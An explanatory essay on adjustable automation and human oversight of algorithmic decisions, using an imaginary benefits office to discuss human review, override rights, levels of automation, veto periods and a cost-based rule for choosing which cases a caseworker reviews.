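# Adjustable automation in algorithmic decisions: human review, override and contestation

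## Who decides, who is affected and what is measured

Adjustable automation is any design in which the level of automation can change while a system is in use. The level of automation is how much of a decision a machine carries out without a human acting or approving, and researchers have proposed several scales for it. The systems concerned make or help make decisions about matters such as loans, welfare benefits, jobs and medication. They need not involve artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also includes systems that run on predefined rules.

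Two groups may want to change how much the machine does. People who operate the system may want to replace its result with their own, and people affected by the decision may want a human to look at their case. Most experiments on control study the operators, while most arguments for a right to challenge automated decisions concern the people affected. Findings about one group do not necessarily hold for the other. For example, if loan officers like being able to correct a credit score, that is weak evidence about what loan applicants want.

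### A benefits office with 1,000 applications a month

An imaginary benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month. For each one, a model recommends approval or refusal and gives a confidence score, a percentage that estimates how likely the recommendation is to be right. A score of 95% is informative only if roughly 95 in every 100 recommendations with that score are right, which the office would have to check.

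The caseworker who uses the model to make decisions is the operator. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The organisation, here the office's management, sets the rules.

Management has the broadest control. It chooses whether caseworkers see all 1,000 applications or only those that fall below a review threshold, the confidence below which the model passes a case to a human. The EDPS warns that without an explicit mechanism for this hand-over, a system may detect high uncertainty and continue anyway. In a benefits system, the EDPS would want a hand-over where, for example, income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. Management also settles more routine but important matters. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes whether the task description states that operators may override the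 system, how many cases an operator may receive per shift, whether the screen shows confidence scores, and whether affected people have a usable way to appeal.

Within those limits, the caseworker can accept a recommendation or override it, which means replacing the machine's result with another. Under the EDPS checklist, operators would also be able to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

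The applicant usually controls much less. He decides what to put on the form and, after a refusal, may be able to ask for human review or contest the decision. To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong or unjustified, and an appeal is the formal procedure for doing so. The applicant does not see the confidence score unless management chooses to show it, and he may not know that a model was involved.

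### What human review requires

In human review, a person with the authority to change the machine's result examines the case. European data protection law treats a decision differently when a human has taken a meaningful part in it, so the authorities that enforce it have set out what makes a review meaningful. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, calls in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) gives a similar list in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, and adds independence, adequate tools and enough time.

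Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper, but the caseworker may hold back even if her job description says she can override any recommendation. The EDPS observes that operators sometimes avoid overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to question it. The AEPD mentions limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and reluctance to question a system the organisation has invested in. In other cases, the authority is never granted. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

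Besides the recommendation and its score, the caseworker needs the application, some account of why the model recommended refusal, and access to facts the model never received, such as hardship that appears in no record. She also needs the competence to use this information, which means knowing the benefit rules and something about where the model tends to make mistakes.

Many arrangements probably fail because reviewers have too little time, and simple arithmetic can show this. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, and would therefore have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute. In the benefits office, suppose that one caseworker has 150 hours a month for reviewing. If she reviews all 1,000 applications, each gets nine minutes. If a review threshold sends her only the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, each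 gets 45 minutes, but the other 800 applicants get no human review. Which arrangement is better depends especially on how many of the model's errors are among its confident recommendations.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026, counts human involvement as meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person. A review that the applicant requests after an automated decision is a separate safeguard, which the ICO calls human intervention. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO asks much the same of this later reviewer, who should have training, access to the original facts and discretion to change the result, and should consider any new evidence from the applicant.

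*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a more philosophical account that covers similar ground and adds motive. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that self-control includes acting autonomously and staying focused on the task. A caseworker on her two-hundredth file of the day may have every formal power and fail only this condition. The 2024 paper also allows the required level of power and knowledge to vary with context, so nine minutes might be enough for a routine renewal but far too little for a disputed disability claim.

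These conditions explain why a person who only confirms the machine's output is not reviewing it. Suppose the caseworker presses "confirm" 1,000 times without opening a file. She has handled every decision, but nothing in any application could have changed what she decided. The Article 29 Working Party regards a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result. The ICO likewise distinguishes active involvement from a "rubber stamp".

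It can be hard to tell from outside whether a caseworker is reviewing files carefully or just approving the model's recommendations, since either can leave a record of 1,000 confirmations. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and the EDPS treats this as a classic case of undue deference. Frequent agreement alone does not establish this, since careful officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Some checks in the EDPS checklist provide better evidence, such as planting simulated errors to see whether operators catch them, or periodically testing how operators decide without the system.

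### Trust, fairness and accuracy

Researchers who study people working with algorithms measure a fairly small set of outcomes. The literature review in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) included trials that measured the accuracy, speed or fairness of decisions, or people's trust or reliance. Each of these terms except speed covers two things that can differ from each other.

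Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of following its output or choosing to use it. A caseworker who distrusts the model may still confirm nearly everything it produces because her daily quota leaves no time to check. Another may trust the model but still work through every refusal herself because a refusal can leave someone unable to pay their rent. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) complain that the literature often uses perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. They use "acceptance" only for willingness to use AI, and treat trust as an influence on it. They also note that trust in a medical system may derive partly from trust in the health service around it. Similarly, an applicant's survey answer about the model may really reflect their view of the benefits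 office.

People can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes the original finding more narrowly, as people discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err. *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI* (2023) lists several explanations researchers have offered for the aversion, including intolerance of errors and the lack of a sense of control. That last explanation is why research on aversion is relevant to adjustable automation. Frequent agreement or disagreement with a model doesn't by itself show that a caseworker has either tendency. For example, a caseworker who often overrides a bad model is not showing algorithm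 aversion.

Perceived fairness is people's judgement that a decision or procedure is fair. Whether it is actually fair depends on the standard used, and people disagree about which to use. One standard is that eligible applicants should face the same risk of wrongful refusal whatever their circumstances. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants with steady wages and 20% of those with irregular income, the system is unfair by that standard. Applicants may still rate it as fair, particularly if the letters are courteous and clear, because each knows only their own case and cannot compare the two rates. People may also rate a procedure that treats them all alike as unfair because they resent how impersonal it is.

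Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and agreement is the share that match the machine's recommendation. Suppose the model is right about 900 of the month's 1,000 applications, and three caseworkers each handle all 1,000.

| Caseworker | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations reversed | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
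| Overrides 100, mostly well | 60 | 40 | 90% | 92% |
| Overrides 100, mostly badly | 30 | 70 | 90% | 86% |

The last two caseworkers have the same agreement rate, but their accuracy differs by six percentage points. An office that logged only overrides could not see this difference.

Computing the last column requires knowing the right answer. For a benefit with clear legal criteria, a full investigation could find it, at some expense. For decisions such as which students a selective college should admit, it is much less clear what would count as the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* avoids the problem by testing only whether a different score would have led to a different decision about the same person. This measures the score's influence, which agreement also fails to capture, since a caseworker may match the model either because she followed it or because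 she would have reached the same result alone.

One change can raise some of these outcomes and lower others. Suppose the model recommends refusal for 300 of the month's applicants, and the caseworker who used to confirm everything now telephones each of them before deciding. Suppose also that more applicants regard the procedure as fair because they have a chance to explain themselves. She overrides 50 refusals, of which 20 were mistaken and 30 were correct, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89% while perceived fairness rises. If the people who persuaded her were mostly those who speak confidently on the telephone, the decisions themselves have also become less fair. At 15 minutes a call, the change takes 75 hours, half of her reviewing time for the month.

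If the numbers 30 and 20 were swapped, accuracy would have risen to 91%, so an office cannot know in advance whether telephone calls will raise or lower accuracy. This measure also counts both kinds of mistake equally. An office that considers refusing an eligible person much worse than paying an ineligible one might keep the calls despite the lower accuracy.

### Outcome control and process control

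Outcome control is the power to change a system's result. The caseworker has full outcome control if she can override any recommendation, and limited outcome control if management allows her only 50 overrides a month. Process control is the power to influence how a result is reached. She would have some process control if management let her help choose which facts about applicants the model uses.

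*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes outcome control as the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions, and process control as control over the development of the tool. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they describe process control more concretely, as users deciding which input factors and algorithms go into training the model. "Appeal" here refers to something that users of the model do with its predictions, whereas an appeal in the ordinary legal sense belongs to the applicant.

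"Process control" is easier to misread because it has two meanings. In research on procedural justice, which studies what makes people regard a procedure as fair, it means the chance to present evidence and argue one's side before somebody else decides. In research on algorithm aversion, it means choosing the model's inputs or its algorithm. An applicant who explains his irregular income over the telephone has the first kind of control but not the second. Choosing the inputs affects all 1,000 recommendations without settling any particular case, while presenting evidence may settle one case but does not change the model. Evidence that one kind of control makes people more willing to use a model, or more satisfied with a decision, does not show that the other would.

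An applicant who asks for human review gains process control, in the procedural-justice sense of being able to present their case, if the reviewer listens to what they add. The reviewer has outcome control, which is the power to decide the case.

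## What a level of automation is

A caseworker's outcome control depends partly on what the software may do without her. The best-known way to describe this is a ten-level scale that began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and often a mechanical arm, that a person controls from a distance. An operator on a ship might tell the arm to unscrew a nut, let a computer work through the steps, and take back control by pulling a stick or pressing a stop button. The scale describes how much of such a job the person hands over to the computer.

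Most researchers cite a later, reworded version, which *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces. The table paraphrases that version and applies each level to one refusal in the benefits office.

| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The caseworker reads the application and decides alone |
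| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every outcome the rules allow, such as a full award, a partial award or a refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software shows only a partial award and a refusal |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends refusal, and the caseworker writes and sends the letter |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Software sends the refusal when she presses "approve" |
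| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | Software sends the refusal after 48 hours unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Software sends the refusal and adds it to a list she receives that evening |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | She learns of the refusal only if she looks up the file |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | She gets an alert only if the software classes the case as unusual |
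| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Software sends the refusal, reports nothing to her and gives her no way to intervene |

When the caseworker confirms recommendations one by one, the office is at level 4 or 5, depending on whether the caseworker or the system sends the letter. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 user studies of AI tools for analysing data and making decisions. They assign levels 4 and 5 to the systems that complete the analysis and then ask people to agree or disagree, and level 3 to most of the chat-based tools, which offer several options. Such studies provide little direct evidence about machines that act before a person agrees.

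### When a person can still stop a refusal

For an applicant, the most important differences on the scale begin at level 5, where nothing happens until the caseworker approves. If she is ill for a week and nobody replaces her, about 250 applications wait, which is a serious hardship for people with no other income. At level 6, the machine acts unless she vetoes in time, so during the same week about 250 decisions go out that nobody has looked at. The two levels may feel similar to the caseworker because she can stop any refusal under either, but they differ in what happens when she does nothing.

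At level 7 the reviewer learns of the refusal only after it has gone out, so she can only correct it. That may be almost as good as preventing it if the office can pay the missing money a few days later. It is much worse if the applicant has lost his flat in the meantime, or if the machine controls medication and has already given the wrong dose.

From level 8 upwards, the caseworker may never hear of a refusal. The office then relies mainly on applicants' complaints to find mistakes. Applicants who don't understand the refusal letter, or who assume the office must be right, are the least likely to have mistakes in their cases corrected.

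These differences also matter legally. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a caseworker who learns of refusals only afterwards has had no meaningful involvement in them. Level 6 is less clear, because a caseworker who read the file and chose not to veto has arguably taken part in the decision, but one whose 48-hour veto window ran out over a weekend has not.

The scale is a reasonable guide to what the caseworker can do but a poor one to what the applicant can do, because the "human" whom the computer informs is the operator. This made sense for undersea work, where the operator handled nuts and valves and no decision subject existed. In the benefits office, the applicant should get a letter at all ten levels, but the level doesn't determine whether that letter mentions a model, gives reasons or explains how to appeal. Two offices at level 7 could therefore tell applicants very different things.

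### A separate level for each stage

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper proposes the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The ten levels describe choices and actions, so they fit the first two stages only loosely, but those stages can also be automated to different degrees.

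Suppose two benefits offices both have an overall level of 5, meaning that software recommends a result and sends the letter once a caseworker approves.

| Stage | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The caseworker asks for pay slips and telephones the applicant (level 1) | Software fetches income records and does not report which ones it used (level 10) |
| Analysing it | She works out the applicant's monthly income and enters it (level 1) | Software calculates the income and shows its working only if she asks (level 8) |
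| Choosing an action | Software recommends refusal (level 4) | Software recommends refusal (level 4) |
| Carrying it out | Software sends the letter if she approves (level 5) | Software sends the letter if she approves (level 5) |

Suppose an applicant's hours were cut by half last month. The caseworker in office A has seen his latest pay slip. The software in office B has fetched last year's tax record, and its recommendation follows correctly from an income he no longer has. The caseworker there sees a sensible recommendation with a high confidence score and approves it. Both offices can truthfully tell him that a person approved the refusal, but the approval is worth much less in office B. There, he most needs a chance to see and correct the income figure.

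Like office B, many of the systems Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed automate the entire analysis and leave people only to agree or disagree. They note that none of the studies of these systems investigated what users wanted. They also complain that researchers have not distinguished a preference for control during the analysis from one for control over the final decision, which is close to the distinction between process control and outcome control. A caseworker in office B who says she wants more control may want to choose which records the software uses, in which case a bigger override button would not help.

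Some researchers combine stages and levels again into a single "degree of automation". Slides published by NASA define the level at each stage as how much of a person's mental and physical work the automation replaces. By this measure office B is far more automated than office A, although neither can send a letter without approval. A machine can therefore do nearly all of the work while a person keeps the authority to make the final decision.

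### Three meanings of "more automation"

An organisation that says it is automating more, or will automate less, could mean at least three things. Suppose the benefits office starts with a caseworker who must approve all 1,000 letters a month and has nine minutes for each.

Management could give the machine more authority in each case. If letters go out after 48 hours unless she objects, all 1,000 applications move from level 5 to level 6.

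Raising the level of automation could also leave a larger share of cases without review. Suppose the caseworker approves only the 200 letters with the lowest confidence scores and the other 800 go out automatically. The machine then has complete authority over the 800, though its authority over the 200 hasn't increased.

Or management could give her less time or information with which to intervene. It might cut her reviewing time from 150 hours to 50, which leaves three minutes per application, or remove the applicants' own statements from her screen. The office would stay at level 5 because every letter would still need her approval, so the level alone would not show the change.

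These changes can go in opposite directions. Sending 800 letters automatically increases the share of cases that are automated, but it also gives her five times as long for each of the other 200. If an office responded to criticism by promising that "a human approves every decision", without adding staff, the most doubtful cases would get less attention.

When an office handles cases at different levels, it is more informative to report the level for each kind of case, the share of cases at that level, and how long a reviewer has for each case. Averaging the levels doesn't help much. If 200 applications are at level 5 and 800 at level 7, the average is 6.6, but the office handles no application at that level, and an applicant cares mainly about which group he was in.

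### Do levels predict what people do?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, hoped the levels would predict how well operators perform, as well as describe systems. Their most influential prediction is the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people should perform better and have less work while the system functions properly, but perform worse when it fails, because they have lost track of what is going on.

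Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), summarise the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 studies that several of them published in 2014. As expected, it found that higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after failures and poorer situation awareness.

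Researchers dispute whether this applies outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students. In those four, performance under routine conditions rose with the degree of automation in a study of airline pilots, fell in one of military personnel, and showed no relationship in the other two. They conclude that levels may predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence of this in complex work.

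They later published an experiment with professional crews in a simulated nuclear control room, where a computerised system helped them follow procedures. Higher automation did not make the crews worse at handling faults, and it improved their awareness of the situation. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of what happens when the automation itself is wrong, because the fault was in a plant valve and the support system kept working. They add that the awareness measure captured which readings the operators considered important, not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern, and with eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.

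The first of these objections seems strong, particularly for decisions about people. The failure that matters in a benefits office is a wrong recommendation, and the experiment included no failures of that kind. But a flaw in the test does not show that the effect exists, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it applies to complex real work is still an open question. The level of automation alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully caseworkers will check the system's recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche found that even studies of systems at the same level, level 4, disagree about whether experts show automation bias.

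A more basic difficulty is that the level on paper may differ from the level in use. Carmakers and regulators use a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which runs from no automation to full automation. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, argue that a car's fixed rating doesn't capture what happens during a drive, since drivers switch features on and off. They had 29 people drive the same simulated route six times, with varying traffic and roadworks, and left them free to use adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car in front. Although the car's capabilities were the same on every drive, the drivers had adaptive cruise control on for less of the time in the more complex conditions. Doing mental arithmetic while driving did not significantly change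 how much they used it.

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a working group's report on aircraft automation, which found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of automation levels in their policies and later dropped those definitions. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations, so the combinations did not form a single series of levels. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

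David Kaber's critical review of the field prompted this exchange, but he wanted to keep the levels and make them more detailed, partly because designers have nothing better. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) also argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical that refinement will help. In their view, decades of unreliable predictions suggest that the concept is faulty, and the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

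### Can control and automation both be high?

Another objection, from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, is that a scale running from "the human decides everything" to "the computer decides everything" implies that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. He proposes two separate dimensions, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture, can adjust the settings and can delete the result.

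The same is possible in the benefits office. Software could collect an applicant's records, highlight an income figure that conflicts with the form, calculate the award under each figure and draft a letter for each. The caseworker could change any input, see the result at once and decide which letter to send. She would have much more automation than a caseworker who does everything by hand, and probably more control, because she could examine possibilities she would never have had time to calculate herself.

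This is a good argument against assuming that an office must remove automation to give its staff more control. But if the software recommends refusal and the caseworker disagrees, the refusal either goes out or it doesn't, so someone has to decide in advance whose view prevails and what happens if she is away. For that action at that moment, more authority for the software does mean less for her. The middle levels of the ten-level scale describe these possibilities quite precisely.

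The scale is thus more useful for specifying authority than for predicting behaviour. An office could rule that no refusal goes out above level 5, and an auditor could check whether any refusal letter was sent before someone pressed "approve". The airlines' experience suggests that such rules should apply to particular actions, not whole systems. For example, the office might let software request missing documents by itself, send approvals automatically and report them afterwards, and send refusals only with a caseworker's approval. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that using many small hierarchies would produce descriptions of unique situations instead of general predictions. That is a problem for a science of automation, but less so for an office writing rules for its own staff, because it needs a description of its own situation.

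### Hard cases

Suppose caseworkers follow a system's recommendations 99% of the time, overriding ten out of every 1,000. Formally the system only advises, so it is at level 4 or 5. Whether this is a fair description depends partly on how accurate the model is. If the model is right 990 times, the ten overrides could have corrected every mistake. If it is right only 900 times, the caseworkers leave at least 90 of the 100 errors uncorrected, even if every override was correct.

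Two levels are useful here, one for the caseworkers' authority and one for how the system operates. If the caseworkers read the files and would notice a planted error, both levels are 5. If they approve planted errors along with everything else, their authority is still at level 5, but the system operates more like level 6, where letters go out unless somebody objects. The caseworkers also remain answerable for the results. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which automation left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do. A caseworker who approves 1,000 letters a month has plenty to do, but the work may have little effect on what any applicant receives.

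One has to settle which decision is in question before asking about its level of automation. Suppose software ranks a month's 1,000 applications by how likely each is to succeed, and caseworkers decide every case by hand, starting from the top. No eligibility decision is automated. But if the caseworkers get through only 900 applications a month, the bottom 100 wait, and might wait again when new applications rank above them. The order of the queue is also a decision, and if nobody approves it, the software makes that decision at level 7 or higher.

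Finally, management might write a simple rule, such as refusing everyone with savings above a fixed limit, and have software apply it to all applicants. The level of automation is high, even though people made the policy and the software has no discretion, because no person acts or approves in the individual case. An applicant whose account holds his mother's money would need someone to look at his case as much as if a machine-learning model had refused him.

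## How the level can be changed

After an office chooses a level of automation for each kind of case, it must decide whether a person or the system may change that level later. Automation is adaptable if a person changes the level, as when a caseworker stops automatic letters because a new benefit rule has come into force. It is adaptive if the system changes the level, as when software stops the letters because caseworkers have overridden an unusual number of its recommendations that week.

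An adaptive system needs something to trigger a change in level. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. In the benefits office, the event could be a rule change, and the performance measure could be the share of planted errors that a caseworker catches. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* notes that a person and a computer can also share the authority to change the level, with each suggesting changes for the other to approve.

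### Should people or software change it?

The main argument for adaptable automation is that people know their own purposes and often know things the system doesn't. A caseworker may have heard that a local factory closed last week, which means many applicants' income records are about to be wrong. A trigger based on past overrides would change the level of automation only after the mistakes had started. *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022) calls the adaptable approach the forefront of human-automation teaming.

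But setting the level takes effort, and people may set it badly. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues studied the effort in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, with students who did three flight-related tasks at once. One task, tracking, switched between manual and automatic. In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants used a system that switched tracking according to their brain activity. In the second, half the participants pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. In both experiments, each remaining participant received the same schedule of switches as someone in the other half, but had no influence over it.

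This is a good design because both halves got the same amount of automation at the same times. Those who had the button did worse at managing resources, another of the tasks, and reported a higher workload. Participants who pressed it more often also did worse at tracking, although people who were struggling may have pressed it more. Workload was also higher with the button than with the brain-based system. *Comparison of a brain-based adaptive system and a manual adaptable system*, the published version, also reports in its abstract that people using the brain-based system were more aware of the gauge settings.

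A button that turns on automation for ten seconds at a time takes unusual effort to use. A manager who sets a review threshold once a month would hardly notice the effort, and the more serious risk is that she sets it badly. She might lower the threshold in busy months so that fewer cases need review, without checking how many more errors get through. Operators may also err by automating too little. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that operators overwhelmingly prefer to keep manual control, even of tasks that a machine could do.

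As a compromise, the system can propose a change and let the person accept or decline it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators, who performed several simulated tasks at once while software estimated their workload. In some sessions the automation took over a task without the aviator's consent, and in others the handover was voluntary. With voluntary handovers, the aviators understood the situation better, relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less time watching a task it had already taken over. Showing them the automation's state and reasons increased their workload, so explaining every proposed change may offset some of the benefit of proposing it.

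Jung (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning*, compared all three arrangements for a much less consequential task, in which chatbots adjusted their tone and style of explanation for online students. In one design the student chose the settings, in another the chatbot changed them when it inferred frustration or confusion, and in a hybrid the chatbot proposed changes that the student could confirm or override. Jung showed 25 students fairly detailed mock-ups and asked which design they would prefer for real study tasks. Eleven (44%) chose the hybrid, eight (32%) the chatbot-controlled design and six (24%) the student-controlled one.

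These differences were not statistically significant, and the exercise was meant to help choose a design to develop further. The comments are more informative than the votes. Students liked the control in the user-controlled design but found that constant adjustments "interrupted the flow" of studying, while some felt "not in control" of the system-driven one. In a later evaluation, 88% of 25 participants preferred the refined hybrid to a chatbot that did not adapt, but this comparison did not test who should control the adaptation. The study is also weak evidence about benefits or loans, because a student who dislikes the chatbot's tone can notice and correct it immediately, and is both the operator and the person affected.

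### Five mechanisms

The distinction between adaptable and adaptive automation does not specify what the person or the system changes. The table applies five common mechanisms to the benefits office.

| Mechanism | Who can use it | When | Can the office still prevent or reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switch | A caseworker or manager | At any time, for later cases | It can prevent later mistakes, but letters that have gone out stay out |
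| Review threshold | Management, or software that adjusts it | Before a letter goes out | Yes below the threshold, but confident mistakes go out |
| Rules by type of case | Management, or each caseworker if management allows it | Before a letter goes out | Yes for the types the rule covers |
| Veto period | A caseworker, with the applicant's help if the office warns him | Between the proposal and the letter | Yes, until the period ends |
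| Undo after action | A caseworker, often after a complaint | After the letter has gone out | Only partly, depending on what has happened since |

A mode switch moves all later cases, or all cases of some kind, to a different level. Before each letter, the software checks the current mode and either sends it or puts it in the caseworker's queue. A switch can be dangerous if its effect is unclear. In the simulator that Halin and colleagues used, drivers could turn off adaptive cruise control only with buttons on the steering wheel. While it was on, pressing the brake pedal did not slow the car. The equivalent in an office would be a "stop" button that halted new recommendations but left last night's batch of letters in the outgoing mail. Managers should be careful about treating each use of the switch as a sign of danger. Halin and colleagues cite research on real driving in which drivers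 often changed levels because the system did not match their expectations or preferences, rather than to avoid an immediate risk.

Rules based on the type of case are simple enough to explain to an applicant. If the rule is that a person reviews every refusal, the software sends each recommended refusal to a caseworker, whatever its confidence score. With 300 refusals a month and 150 hours of reviewing time, each gets half an hour. The rule works even if the confidence scores are worthless, which is a major advantage over a threshold. It doesn't catch mistaken approvals or outcomes that amount to a refusal but aren't labelled as one, such as closing a file because a document is missing.

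*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software office assistants that let individual users add rules restricting what the assistant could do. Some users forbade their assistant to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to act alone in certain situations. The software also avoided any earlier step that could lead to a forbidden situation. A benefits office would need the same precaution. If its software may not refuse anyone benefits on its own, it should also not be able to set a deadline that triggers an automatic refusal when it expires.

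A veto period puts an action at level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the software goes ahead unless the caseworker objects in time. Whether this protects anyone depends on how many proposals arrive during the period. The office receives about 50 applications each working day, and she needs seven and a half hours to examine them all at nine minutes each. If she is ill for a day, she can examine the 50 proposals she missed only by rushing others. The office should count the period in working days, so that it can't run out over a weekend, and could pause it whenever she is absent or has more proposals than she can read.

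The office could use the same period to warn the applicant. A letter could tell him that the office plans to refuse his application in ten working days and show the income figure behind the decision, so that he has a chance to send a newer pay slip. He has more motive than anyone to look for a mistake, and although he can't veto the refusal, he may give the caseworker a reason to do so.

Undo is the weakest of these protections because somebody must first notice the error, and by then it has begun to have effects. For each letter, the office needs to keep the previous award, the inputs and the model version, so that it can restore the award and find other applicants with the same problem. If the office pays the missing money late, the applicant still owes interest on any loan he took out to buy food. Reversing a mistaken approval may also harm the applicant, who has probably spent the money.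 The office can make undo more effective by delaying what is hardest to reverse, for example by continuing an existing payment for a month after a refusal.

### The threshold rule

The main problem with a review threshold is where to set it. The usual starting point is *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the system should reject a case when the expected penalty for error exceeds the penalty for rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example for yes-or-no decisions. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the system should answer "yes" only when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, and "no" only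 when it is below 0.2.

In Chow's model, rejecting a case has a fixed cost. In an office, the rejected case goes to a person who takes time over it and may also get it wrong. Let *m* be the probability that the machine is wrong about a case, *h* the probability that the human is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. Leaving the case to the machine has an expected cost of *mE*. Reviewing it has an expected cost of *hE* + *R*. Review is therefore worthwhile when *mE* > *hE* + *R*, or

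*m* − *h* > *R* / *E*.

A person should review a case when the machine's error rate exceeds the person's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

Suppose the benefits office gets a somewhat better model. Of the month's 1,000 applications, 600 are easy for the model, and it gets 2% of them wrong. It gets 10% of the next 300 wrong and 30% of the last 100. Caseworkers get 8% wrong in every group.

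| Who decides | Errors in the 600 | Errors in the 300 | Errors in the 100 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 12 | 30 | 30 | 72 |
| Caseworkers decide everything | 48 | 24 | 8 | 80 |
| Caseworkers review the last 100 | 12 | 30 | 8 | 50 |
| Caseworkers review the last 400 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 44 |

Dividing the work between the machine and the caseworkers produces far fewer errors than leaving it all to either one. Which cases the caseworkers review also matters a lot. Reviewing the 600 easy cases would add 36 errors, so it would be a mistake even if reviews were free.

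The last two rows show that the choice of which applications to review depends on the costs. Reviewing the hardest 100 applications prevents 22 errors, or about one for every five reviews. Adding the 300 middling ones prevents only six more, or one for every 50 reviews. If a review costs £10 and an error £200, *R* / *E* is 0.05. The difference in error rates is above this for the hardest group (0.22) but below it for the middling one (0.02), so caseworkers should review only the hardest. If an error costs £1,000, *R* / *E* falls to 0.01 and they should review both groups.

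An office could reasonably use both figures, £1,000 for a wrongful refusal and £200 for a wrongful payment. With human error at 8%, it would review refusals when the machine's error probability was above 9%, and approvals when it was above 13%. Setting these amounts involves a value judgement. A manager who counts only the office's own expenses might put a low cost on a wrongful refusal, because most of the loss falls on the applicant.

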